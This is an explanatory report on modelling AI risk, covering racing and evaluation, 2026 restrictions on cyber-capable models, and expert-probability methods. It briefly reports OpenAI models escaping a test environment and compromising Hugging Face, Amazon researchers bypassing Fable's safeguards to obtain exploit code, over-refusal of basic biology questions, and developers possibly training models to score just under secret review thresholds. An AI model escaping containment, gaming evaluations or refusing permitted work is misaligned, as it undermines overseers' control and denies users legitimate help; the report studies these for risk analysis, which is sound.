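So firms sometimes pause despite racing pressure. The pauses came soon after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although OpenAI said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident. The timing fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that firms hold back when they believe the shared risk is high. Competition may still have shortened or delayed the pauses.

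Outside testing seems to be expanding, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the most public record. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that both are expanding their work with outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving testers early versions of models, some with fewer safeguards so that testers could see what the models were capable of. But outside testing was limited to begin with. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how outsiders often used to test only the final version, shortly before release, and so couldn't catch dangers that arose earlier inside the company. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing holds regardless.

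Testing time and outside access can therefore move in opposite directions. In the running example, evaluation counts as thin if either one falls short, so a developer that gives outsiders excellent access for only ten days would get the same label as one that shuts them out. A modeller with enough data should record the two separately, because racing may shorten testing time without reducing outside access.

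### When competition or regulation changes the incentive

Competition can also push companies towards safety when customers notice failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several firms that build products on it. Accidents such as bad legal advice cost those firms money. A firm that prevents them has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so each firm generally invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

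With more competition, the firms' safety level can exceed the level that is best for the industry by more, even while safety itself falls. In an invented case, the products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, and the provider does too little safety work to affect the firms' total. Tsoy's formulas then put the safety level 15% above the industry's best level with two firms and 53% above it with five. But the safety level itself is 17% lower with five firms than with two, because each firm sells less and has less to gain from preventing accidents. The excess grows only because the industry's best level falls faster.

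Tsoy's main model has a single provider, so it doesn't cover rivalry between the companies that build the most advanced AI models, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. The provider may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit of a safer model. The lesson for the arrow is that competition is more likely to support testing for faults that customers can see and punish, such as rude or unreliable answers, than testing for abilities that would help an attacker harm someone else.

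A safety rule can weaken a developer's testing even without a race. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's model for a particular use. The two share revenue that depends on the final level of safety.

An example with invented numbers shows how a safety rule can backfire. Suppose each unit of final safety earns each company 1, and each company's cost is half the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each adds 1 unit, so final safety is 2 and the developer's profit is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 1.6. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist has to add all 1.6 units, at a cost of 1.28, and still makes a profit of 0.32. The developer makes 1.6, more than the 1.5 it made without the rule, so it does no safety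 work and final safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

Laufer and colleagues found that suitable requirements on both companies can avoid this backfiring effect and raise safety. Tsoy's model, which has different cost assumptions and explicit competition, doesn't produce the effect, so it is a possibility to check rather than a general law. If a developer's testing falls after a new rule, the fall could be a response to the rule, and attributing all of it to competition would overstate the link from racing to weaker evaluation.

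### The sign, strength and confidence

The evidence supports keeping the minus sign, with moderate confidence. Several models explain why racing would reduce testing, people in the experiment tended to match a rival's unsafe move, and insiders at one leading company reported the same pattern. Confidence would be higher if any of this evidence compared the same developer under more and less competition. A good test would check, across many releases, whether testing time falls when a rival announces a model, controlling for automation and for how dangerous each new model might be.

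The strength of the effect is much less certain. The experiment's figure of 1.8 to 1.9 can't go into the model because it measures a response to a rival's behaviour, not the effect of racing pressure. The pauses of 2026 suggest that the effect is weaker when developers think a disaster is likely. The growth of outside testing suggests that racing affects the length of tests more than outsiders' access to them.

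The running example can reasonably start with a moderate effect, where high racing pressure makes thin evaluation more likely but far from certain. Confidence in that estimate is low, so the modeller should also run the example with a strong effect and with no effect. The one-month delay is a guess too. It may suit a developer that shortens a test after a rival's announcement, but a company's safety policy could take much longer to change.

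## Does misuse lead to a security lockdown, and what follows?

In the running example, misuse tightens the lockdown within a month, and the lockdown then affects misuse, evaluation and racing. Those arrows were only plausible guesses, but a modeller can check them against events in 2026, when the US government and two leading developers restricted access to several powerful models.

Most of these restrictions concerned the ability to find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Defenders can use this ability to repair systems before attackers use it to break in.

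### What set off the restrictions

In April, Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* reports that about 150 organisations received it and that they found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems.

On June 9 Anthropic released a successor in two versions, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable, but it came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. Approved defenders got Mythos without the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic says it split the release because it feared misuse, and the design fits that account because the two versions differ only on dangerous subjects. Anthropic also added one of Fable's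 classifiers because it had already detected large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities by training other models on its answers.

Three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

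Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. They did not attack anyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and that nobody had shown the company a bypass that led to harm. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the danger. Outsiders could not check its account against the order, which the government had not published, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out.

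One commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects that officials were not seriously worried about the model and instead wanted to hurt Anthropic. They had been feuding with the company for almost a year, since it insisted on limits to the military use of Claude. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, describes the feud at length but allows that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

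The nearest test of how officials treated a company they had no quarrel with is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Officials cleared a broad release by July 8. This supports the view that they were worried about the models themselves. But the government only made a request to OpenAI, while it gave Anthropic an order, and OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased officials. Feared misuse therefore probably contributed to the June 12 order, but it's unclear whether that fear would have been enough without the feud.

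| Restriction | What came before it | Role of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview goes only to selected organisations, April | Anthropic finds that it is very good at hacking | Feared misuse caused it |
| Executive order sets up government reviews of new models, June 2 | Anthropic's announcement of Mythos | Feared misuse contributed |
| Anthropic splits Fable from Mythos, June 9 | The same abilities, and attempts to copy Claude | Feared misuse caused it; copying contributed |
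| Commerce Department restricts both, June 12 | Amazon's report of a bypass | Feared misuse probably contributed |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6, June 26 | The order to Anthropic and a government request | Feared misuse probably contributed |

No known cyberattack using the restricted model came first in any of these cases. This is a problem for the running example, which measures misuse by counting confirmed attacks. The Commerce Department could still have acted if that count had been zero in June.

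If attacks drive the lockdown, the balancing loop between misuse and lockdown should loosen it as attacks become rare. If officials respond to what a model *could* do, the lockdown can stay tight without any attacks until someone changes the model or its safeguards. The June order ended roughly this way. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30.

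The case also suggests an arrow that the running example leaves out, from evaluation to lockdown. Amazon's researchers were acting as outside testers, and their finding led to the restriction. If lockdown in turn weakens evaluation, the two arrows form a balancing loop. A developer might also let fewer outsiders test a model if a minor finding could take the product off the market. After the order, Anthropic instead launched a programme for security researchers to submit bypasses of Fable's safeguards, but a company with less to gain from a reputation for safety might not do the same.

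### How long the responses took

The running example has a one-month delay between misuse and lockdown, but an emergency order would come sooner and a set of rules would take longer.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fable's release, June 9 | Order to Anthropic, June 12 | 3 days |
| Order to Anthropic, June 12 | Mythos 5 approved for some US organisations, June 26 | 14 days |
| Order to Anthropic, June 12 | Fable available again, July 1 | 19 days |
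| Announcement of Mythos, April | Executive order, June 2 | 1 to 2 months |
| Executive order, June 2 | Date on the government's review framework, July 31 | 59 days |

The first row gives the time from release because Anthropic doesn't say when Amazon's researchers made their discovery. The delays in the last two rows add up to three or four months, from the first alarm about Mythos to a written procedure. A modeller could draw two arrows, one for emergency orders with a delay of a few days and one for standing rules with a delay of about four months, then run a simulation to test whether using two arrows makes a difference over three years.

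The June order was fast partly because of its legal route. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the department sent a letter to one company under existing export laws, so it needed no new legislation. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of remote software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. A customer of Anthropic sued to overturn the order. If courts reject this use of the law, the next emergency order could take longer.

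Responses to accidents are harder to time. OpenAI paused training in August, soon after the Hugging Face break-in, but its account doesn't support the idea that the break-in caused the pause, so the gap between them isn't a reliable measure of response time.

Measured delays also tend to be too short, because they leave out incidents that nobody has responded to yet. An analyst who collects only famous restrictions will therefore make governments look quicker than they are. Suppose that three of five incidents led to restrictions after 0.1, 0.5 and 2 months, and the other two had led to none after six months. The average of the three known delays is about 0.9 months, but the median for all five is 2 months, because the two unknown delays must be longer than six months.

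### Does restricting a model reduce misuse?

The evidence that Fable's classifiers make misuse harder is fairly good. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding bypasses, and over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal bypass (one that switches off the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks). An outside partner found that Fable complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner tried 30 publicly known bypass techniques. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards a universal bypass in a brief test. These tests measure how hard an attacker would have to work, not how many attackers gave up or what the others did instead.

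The case for switching a model off altogether is weaker, because attackers may have substitutes. When Anthropic repeated the work in Amazon's report, less capable models such as GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those flaws. Withdrawing Fable therefore did little to keep that ability from attackers, but it may have kept more dangerous abilities from anyone who could have extended Amazon's technique.

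Substitutes are especially hard to restrict if their developers have published the weights. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and argues that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints.

A lockdown can also hinder defenders. The June order covered Mythos 5, the version meant for them. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the loss over two weeks was probably small. But ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that even after the order ended, only US organisations with government approval got Mythos 5 back. Hospitals and power companies in other countries would have had to wait longer for access.

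Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers use a leading model in ten serious attacks a year. A lockdown cuts off their access, but seven of the attacks still succeed with a weaker model, so it prevents three. If the lockdown also slows defenders' repairs to their systems, and this allows four more attacks, the total rises from ten to eleven.

The running example counts only attacks that used a leading model, so the seven attackers who switched would drop out of the figures and this would count as a success. An analyst who wants to know whether lockdown reduces harm should count all serious AI-assisted attacks, whichever AI model was used.

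This supports keeping a minus sign for restrictions that target dangerous requests and leave defenders with access, but the sign for a complete withdrawal is uncertain.

### Does secrecy reduce checking?

The running example assumes that outside testers lose access under a lockdown, and the June order did have this effect for a time. It covered any foreign national, so it would have barred the staff of the UK institute that had been testing Fable's safeguards. But other testing increased. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extremely strong. Anthropic then promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their tests.

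Fewer people could test the models during the lockdown, but those who remained may have tested them more thoroughly. Outsiders, however, are unlikely to see what these testers find. In June the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results for the most advanced models.

The government's review framework follows the same pattern. Under the June 2 executive order, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework calls for high-security storage and detailed logs of everyone who uses a model under review. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the test of a model's hacking abilities and the score above which a model needs review are both classified.

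There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer who knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and attackers could use detailed results to choose a model. But the White House chose not to publish the framework, which sets out who gets access and on what terms, even though the executive order did not classify it.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on August 7 under the US freedom of information law and later sued. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the records would lose their value within weeks, because new models were already going through the secret process. The Trump administration refused the request on October 30, twelve weeks later, enough time for almost three full consecutive reviews. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports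 that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government withheld all 30 records it found. It said disclosing some of them could cause "grave damage to national security", and also cited commercial confidentiality and the privacy of legal advice and internal discussions. One record is the seven-page framework. Another 28 are messages telling AI developers which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The government's index describes these partners as drawn from confidential customer lists. If so, early access may go mainly to organisations that want to use the model for defence, and these organisations may have neither the time nor the skills to check the developer's safety claims.

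It is also unclear whether foreign testers can take part. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the United States could lose testing like that of the UK institute, which made progress against Fable's safeguards.

A tight lockdown can still allow independent testing. A tester can work in a secure room, with every action logged, and publish a conclusion that doesn't help attackers. Apollo Research's proposal to embed outside evaluators within AI companies relies on a similar combination of security and access. For this to work, testers must be able to publish bad news without being removed. If the developer or the government chooses the testers and can remove them in secret, outsiders can't tell whether the testing is independent.

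The framework also depends on a release. If a developer keeps its strongest model for its own staff, a review tied to the release date may never begin. Outsiders couldn't misuse that model unless someone stole it, but the public might know nothing about accidents inside the company.

The running example can't represent most of this. It would count a full 30-day government review as thorough evaluation, even if nobody outside the government learned the result. A better model would separate testing from public scrutiny. The 2026 evidence gives good support for a negative arrow from lockdown to scrutiny, but the sign of the arrow from lockdown to testing is disputed, because vetted testers may gain more access than other outsiders lose.

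### Does lockdown add to racing pressure?

The running example assumes that a lockdown makes developers more afraid of falling behind because they see less of one another's work. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, argues instead that US limits on releasing and exporting models threaten to hand Chinese rivals a victory. A developer with that fear would feel more pressure to race as soon as a rule held it back, well before the twelve months the example allows.

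However, a lockdown could also reduce racing pressure. If every serious competitor must wait for the same 30-day review, finishing a model one week early may be worth less. Rules can also reduce the number of competitors. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework. *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) notes that the largest companies already have the security teams and government contacts that such a review requires. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, having fewer teams generally reduces corner-cutting, although the remaining companies would also face fewer competitors who might expose their mistakes.

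Restrictions can bring a release forward. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable safely as soon as possible, and accepted overly broad safeguards to do so, such as sending most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. If Anthropic had been unable to restrict the dangerous subjects, the public might have waited longer to use the model for anything else. The safeguards burdened legitimate users, and the burden grew after the June order. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that the restored model refused basic biology questions and was more restricted in coding.

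OpenAI objected to government-controlled access as a long-term arrangement, but its objection doesn't show that it sped up or slowed down its work in response. The sign of this arrow is disputed because effects in both directions are plausible and neither has been measured.

These events don't support the disputed arrow from misuse to racing. Government restrictions caused the delays to Fable and GPT-5.6, so the path through lockdown already includes them, and a second arrow to show fear of misuse slowing racing would count them twice. A delayed release also doesn't mean that the incentive to release early has fallen, since a company that has lost three weeks may be in more of a hurry.

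### What to change in the running example

| Arrow | Starting sign | Support for the sign | What to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse → lockdown | + | Good for feared misuse, weak for actual attacks | Delay of three days or four months |
| Lockdown → misuse | − | Moderate for targeted restrictions, disputed for complete withdrawal | No effect, or a plus |
| Lockdown → evaluation | − | Good for public scrutiny, disputed for testing | A plus |
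| Lockdown → racing | + | Disputed | A minus, or a delay of one month |
| Misuse → racing | − | Disputed | A plus, or no arrow |
| Evaluation → lockdown | No arrow | One clear case | A plus |

The example keeps its starting signs, which keeps it small and makes its later results easy to compare. The variations matter most for the arrow from lockdown to evaluation. A minus sign there makes the loop through misuse reinforcing. If the lockdown instead brings in vetted testers who find the next dangerous ability sooner, the sign is plus and the loop becomes balancing.

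## Asking experts for probabilities and combining them

Nobody has measured most of the links in the running example, so a modeller who wants probabilities has to ask experts. Probabilistic cross-impact analysis, the original form of the method, takes experts' estimates for single events and pairs of events and calculates what they imply for the whole set. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends that AI developers use this method before particularly important decisions, such as releasing a new model, although the review found no empirical studies of the method's accuracy.

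### Three linked events

The following example takes racing and evaluation from the running example and adds a serious incident, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals. All the numbers are invented. Over the next year:

- Intense racing has a 60% chance.
- Thin evaluation has a 70% chance with intense racing and a 20% chance without it.
- A serious incident has a 30% chance with thin evaluation and a 10% chance with thorough evaluation.

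Racing affects the incident only through evaluation. The overall chances are

thin evaluation: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50
serious incident: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20

The probability that all three events happen is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.126. If the events were independent, it would be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06, less than half as much.

The same probabilities allow a first comparison of interventions. Without racing, the probability of thin evaluation falls to 0.2, and the probability of the incident falls to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14. If a regulator could guarantee thorough evaluation, the probability of the incident would fall to 0.10. Guaranteeing thorough evaluation helps more because evaluation is sometimes thin even without a race.

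But 0.14 and 0.10 are right only if the conditional probabilities reflect causal effects. If developers' carelessness separately caused both the thin testing and the incidents, experts could give the same answers, but forcing more testing would leave the chance of an incident at 20%.

### How the simulation works

Three events in a chain need only pencil and paper. A study with dozens of events and effects in many directions needs a computer. Gordon describes the procedure as follows:

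1. Experts give each event an initial probability.
2. For every ordered pair, they say how likely the second event would be if the first happened.
3. The analyst turns each answer into an odds ratio.
4. The computer picks an event at random and draws a random number between 0 and 1. The event happens if the number is below its probability.
5. The computer updates the odds of the other events.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until it has decided every event. This is one play.
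7. After many plays, the share in which an event happened is its new probability.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the update in step 5 is

new odds = initial odds × odds ratio.

Thin evaluation starts at a probability of 50%, which is odds of 1. If racing happens, the probability rises to 70%, which is odds of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, so the odds ratio is 2.33/1 = 2.33. If racing doesn't happen, the probability falls to 20%, which is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the computer uses an odds ratio of 0.25/1 = 0.25 instead.

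*Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid* (Schindler, 1979) traces the different rule used in the first computer version and the criticisms of it. When one event happened, the rule essentially raised or lowered another event's probability *p* by *s* × *p*(1 − *p*), where *s* is the strength of the effect, from 0 to 1, and is smaller the later the first event happens. Even the strongest effect could therefore raise a probability of 5% to only 9.75%. One critic, Selwyn Enzer, objected that this rules out cases in which one event makes a very unlikely one likely. The early version also assumed that an event had no effect if it didn't happen. In the worked example, the probability of thin evaluation would then stay at 50% without racing and be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 62% overall. Using one odds ratio for when the first event happens and another for when it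 doesn't solves both problems.

### Why the order matters

Picking events at random creates another problem. If the computer decides the incident before evaluation, it uses the initial 20%, and evaluation can no longer affect the result. With only the two causal effects in the matrix, the chance of all three events depends on the order:

| Order of decisions | Chance of all three |
|---|---|
| Racing, evaluation, incident | 12.6% |
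| Evaluation, racing, incident | 9.0% |
| Evaluation, incident, racing | 9.0% |
| Racing, incident, evaluation | 8.4% |
| Incident, racing, evaluation | 8.4% |
| Incident, evaluation, racing | 6.0% |

A random order gives the average, 8.9%, instead of the correct 12.6%. Each event's individual probability is the same in every row, so an analyst who looked only at those probabilities wouldn't notice the error.

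The problem is worse when someone tests a policy. In an illustrative study of the chemical industry, Gordon supposes that government intervention in innovation would raise the chance of declining returns on research from 20% to 40%. But when he makes intervention certain and runs the matrix again, the chance rises only to 29%. All eight such results from his two tests are within a percentage point of halfway between the initial probability and the conditional probability in the matrix. Deciding events in random order would produce this pattern, because half of the plays decide the affected event before the policy event. In the worked example, guaranteeing thorough evaluation would appear to cut the chance of an incident from 20% to 15%, but the experts' answers imply a cut to 10%.

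The remedy is to decide the policy event first and then the others in causal order. Gordon's first computer study partly did this by first deciding the events that had to precede others. But a loop such as the one through lockdown, evaluation and misuse has no natural starting point, so the modeller has to split each driver by date, with this year's lockdown affecting next year's evaluation.

The calculation can also count indirect effects twice. An expert asked "How likely is an incident if racing is intense?" should answer 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 24%, which already includes the effect through evaluation. If the computer multiplies the odds for racing and then again for thin evaluation, the chance of an incident comes out at 35% instead of 30%. Experts should therefore be asked how much racing changes the chance of an incident when evaluation is held fixed, and in this example the right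 answer is "not at all".

### When the answers contradict each other

Suppose an expert gives racing 60% and thin evaluation 50%, then says that thin evaluation has a 90% chance if racing is intense. Both would happen with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%, which is more than the expert's total for thin evaluation. There is a lower limit too. The two initial probabilities add up to 110%, so the events must coincide at least 10% of the time. The chance of thin evaluation given racing must therefore lie between

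(0.5 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.6 ≈ 0.17 and 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83.

An analyst can remove the contradiction by adjusting one number, but each adjustment has implications for the others. Lowering 90% to 83% implies that evaluation is never thin without racing, because the cases with racing then account for the whole 50%. Raising the overall probability of thin evaluation from 50% to 54% implies the same. If the expert believes that evaluation would be thin 20% of the time without racing, the overall figure has to rise to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%. A program that makes the smallest possible change will tend to stop at the first value that removes the contradiction, and so attribute an extreme view to an expert who may not hold it.

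Gordon recommends asking the participants again, because only they can decide which judgement to change, and they may learn something from the contradiction. In a survey about AI risk, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024, *Conditional Trees*) automated part of this with software that checked answers against the upper limit and prompted forecasters to revise any that exceeded it. The researchers then followed up on the remaining contradictions.

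Answers can satisfy these limits and still be impossible together. Suppose three developers each have a 50% chance of being the first to release a certain kind of model. If one is first, the others can't be, so every conditional probability is zero. Each pair satisfies the limits, but the three chances add up to 150%.

Gordon's chemical-industry matrix contains a less obvious contradiction. It gives a sixfold growth in the use of plastics a 15% chance and government intervention a 20% chance. If the growth happens, the chance of intervention rises to 30%, so the probability of both is 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5%. If intervention happens, the chance of the growth falls to 10%, so the probability of both is 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%. These results should be equal, but they differ even though the 30% and the 10% are each within the limits.

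Yet the two answers make sense as descriptions of causes. More plastic leads people to demand regulation, and regulation limits plastic. But "If X happens, how likely is Y?" can mean either "if someone made X happen" or "if you learned that X had happened". In the worked example, learning of an incident raises the probability that evaluation was thin from 50% to 0.15/0.20 = 75%, although the incident didn't cause the thin evaluation. A modeller should tell experts which meaning is intended, then use a calculation that fits it.

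### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network avoids several of these problems. It is a diagram in which arrows connect the variables, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. The worked example is a small network, with arrows from racing to evaluation and from evaluation to the incident. Its five numbers determine the chance of every combination of the three events. Experts don't estimate the overall 50% and 20% separately, so their answers can't contradict those figures.

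The network also reduces the number of questions experts have to answer. A full matrix for the 24 risks in the survey by Saeri and colleagues would require 552 questions about pairs, and even those wouldn't cover cases in which two risks together have an effect that neither has alone. Specifying the chance of every combination of ten yes-or-no events takes 1,023 numbers, but if no event has more than two direct causes, a network needs at most 40. However, leaving out an arrow between two events means claiming that neither directly affects the other.

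Turoff and Bañuls (2011), in *Major Extensions to Cross-Impact Analysis*, similarly reduce the number of estimates needed for a cross-impact matrix. They assume that nothing in the model affects the starting conditions and that the final outcomes affect nothing else. Their 18-event example about software projects needed about 196 estimates, instead of the 306 in a full matrix. They also convert probabilities into influences that can be added up, with a separate term for events left out of the model. These terms made up only 9% of the total influence. But Turoff supplied all the estimates, so the 9% reflects one person's beliefs and can't show that the model left out little.

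A modeller can save effort by checking which of the experts' answers most affect the result. Raising the chance of thin evaluation under racing from 70% to 80% increases the chance of an incident only from 20% to 21.2%. The chance of an incident rises to 25% if its probability under thorough evaluation is 20% instead of 10%, so the experts' time is better spent on estimating that probability.

Bayesian networks are also easy to update after an event. After an incident, the probability that racing was intense rises from 60% to 72%, and the probability of thin evaluation rises to 75%. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that this kind of updating could help set limits on acceptable AI risk, because new evidence can correct experts' initial assumptions. It describes such networks as underexplored in AI risk management.

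The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, so modelling feedback again requires a separate copy of each driver for each period. The running example's four drivers would become twelve variables over three years, and the experts would need to say how last year's lockdown affects this year's evaluation.

### A network for AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent application. It presents nine networks for different kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable attackers. Each network estimates yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per successful attempt.

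An attempt succeeds only if the attacker completes every necessary step, so the networks also multiply the chances for the steps. Modest help from AI on each step can therefore raise the overall chance of success considerably. To use invented numbers, if an attacker has an 80% chance of completing each of five steps, the attempt has a 33% chance of success. If AI raises the chance for each step to 90%, the overall chance rises to 59%.

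Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor without useful AI, based on past attacks and expert review. They then asked experts how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular hacking task from one of two existing tests, Cybench and BountyBench. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, they asked each expert for 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of task difficulty. Each estimate came with a range, a level of confidence and a written reason. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part.

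The experts answered alone, discussed their disagreements online, then answered alone again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out this procedure, in which the organisers focus the discussion on the largest disagreements. In 1979, Schindler had already cited evidence favouring private estimates before and after a discussion over a Delphi survey with anonymous feedback.

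Recruiting experts for all nine networks would have been slow and expensive, so for the other eight the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware network, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the resulting total increase in risk was sometimes less than a tenth of the human experts' figure. Agreement on the probabilities therefore doesn't show that the model's total is reliable.

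The networks estimated that the AI models available in October 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine kinds of attack. In the other two, AI appeared to reduce it, partly because of how the language model expressed uncertainty. Suppose an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 10% chance of costing $50 million, so the average is $5.9 million. If the language model replaces this with a narrow range around $1 million, the average falls to about $1 million, even though there is no evidence that attacks have become less harmful.

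Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and AI models have become much better at hacking since October 2025. The structure may be more useful than the results, because it shows where two people disagree. For example, one may expect more attackers and the other more damage per attack.

The main gap for studying interactions is that the networks assume attackers have full access to the AI model and leave out new defences, so a lockdown can't change anything in them. The networks could help estimate how much damage a more capable AI model would allow, but the modeller would have to add the arrows to and from lockdown.

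Biological weapons are harder to model this way. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* builds a simple model from historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applied Murray and colleagues' approach to both cyberattacks and biological risk. It found enough public data to calibrate the cyber model, but the biological evidence was too thin to support a numerical threshold. In such cases, a modeller may prefer the rough influence scores of cross-impact balances, which imply less precision.

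### Conditional trees

A conditional tree is a simpler kind of Bayesian network. It starts with an outcome and adds earlier events that would make a forecaster more or less worried about it. McCaslin and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute, used such trees to find out which events would most change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100.

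Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting near-term events. Most interviews lasted about an hour and traced a sequence of increasingly strong warning signs. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers selected a smaller set for longer surveys of superforecasters and 11 experts.

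The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts at 16.8%. The table shows how many times as high their estimates would become if certain events happened:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| By 2030, specialists judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible | 1.9 | 0.8 |
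| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI system that seeks power | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 23.2 | Not asked |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and demonstrably aligned | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The averages hide a lot of disagreement. One superforecaster gave the event in the top row a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. That answer alone contributes 12.5 to the average of 13.4. The other seven superforecasters expected almost no change in risk on average. Each expert answered only some of the questions, so some expert figures come from as few as five people.

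The bottom row shows why these multipliers can't be used as causal effects. On average, superforecasters would worry less about extinction if nobody had built a capable, aligned system by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the forecasters took this as a sign that nobody had built a highly capable system at all. This doesn't mean that preventing alignment would make people safer. The researchers didn't restrict their trees to causal links, which is reasonable for choosing warning signs but not for choosing interventions.

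A modeller also can't multiply the effects of several events together. The superforecasters' multipliers for the top four rows give 13.4 × 1.9 × 2.4 × 23.2, or about 1,400. Starting from 0.25%, that would make extinction more than 100% likely. Seven of the superforecasters also directly considered all 16 combinations of these four events happening or not. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction would be only 10.7 times as high if all four happened. Part of the gap comes from different ways of averaging, but the events also provide overlapping evidence of danger, so someone who has already seen AI kill a million people learns less from a further warning sign.

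The researchers compared questions by how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction each answer would remove on average. For superforecasters, the answer to the top-ranked 2030 question would remove 3.6%. Even a factor that greatly changes the risk can have a low percentage on this measure. In the worked example, thin evaluation triples the risk of an incident, but learning whether evaluation was thin would remove about 6% of the uncertainty. Questions about 2030 from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites (*p* = 0.025).

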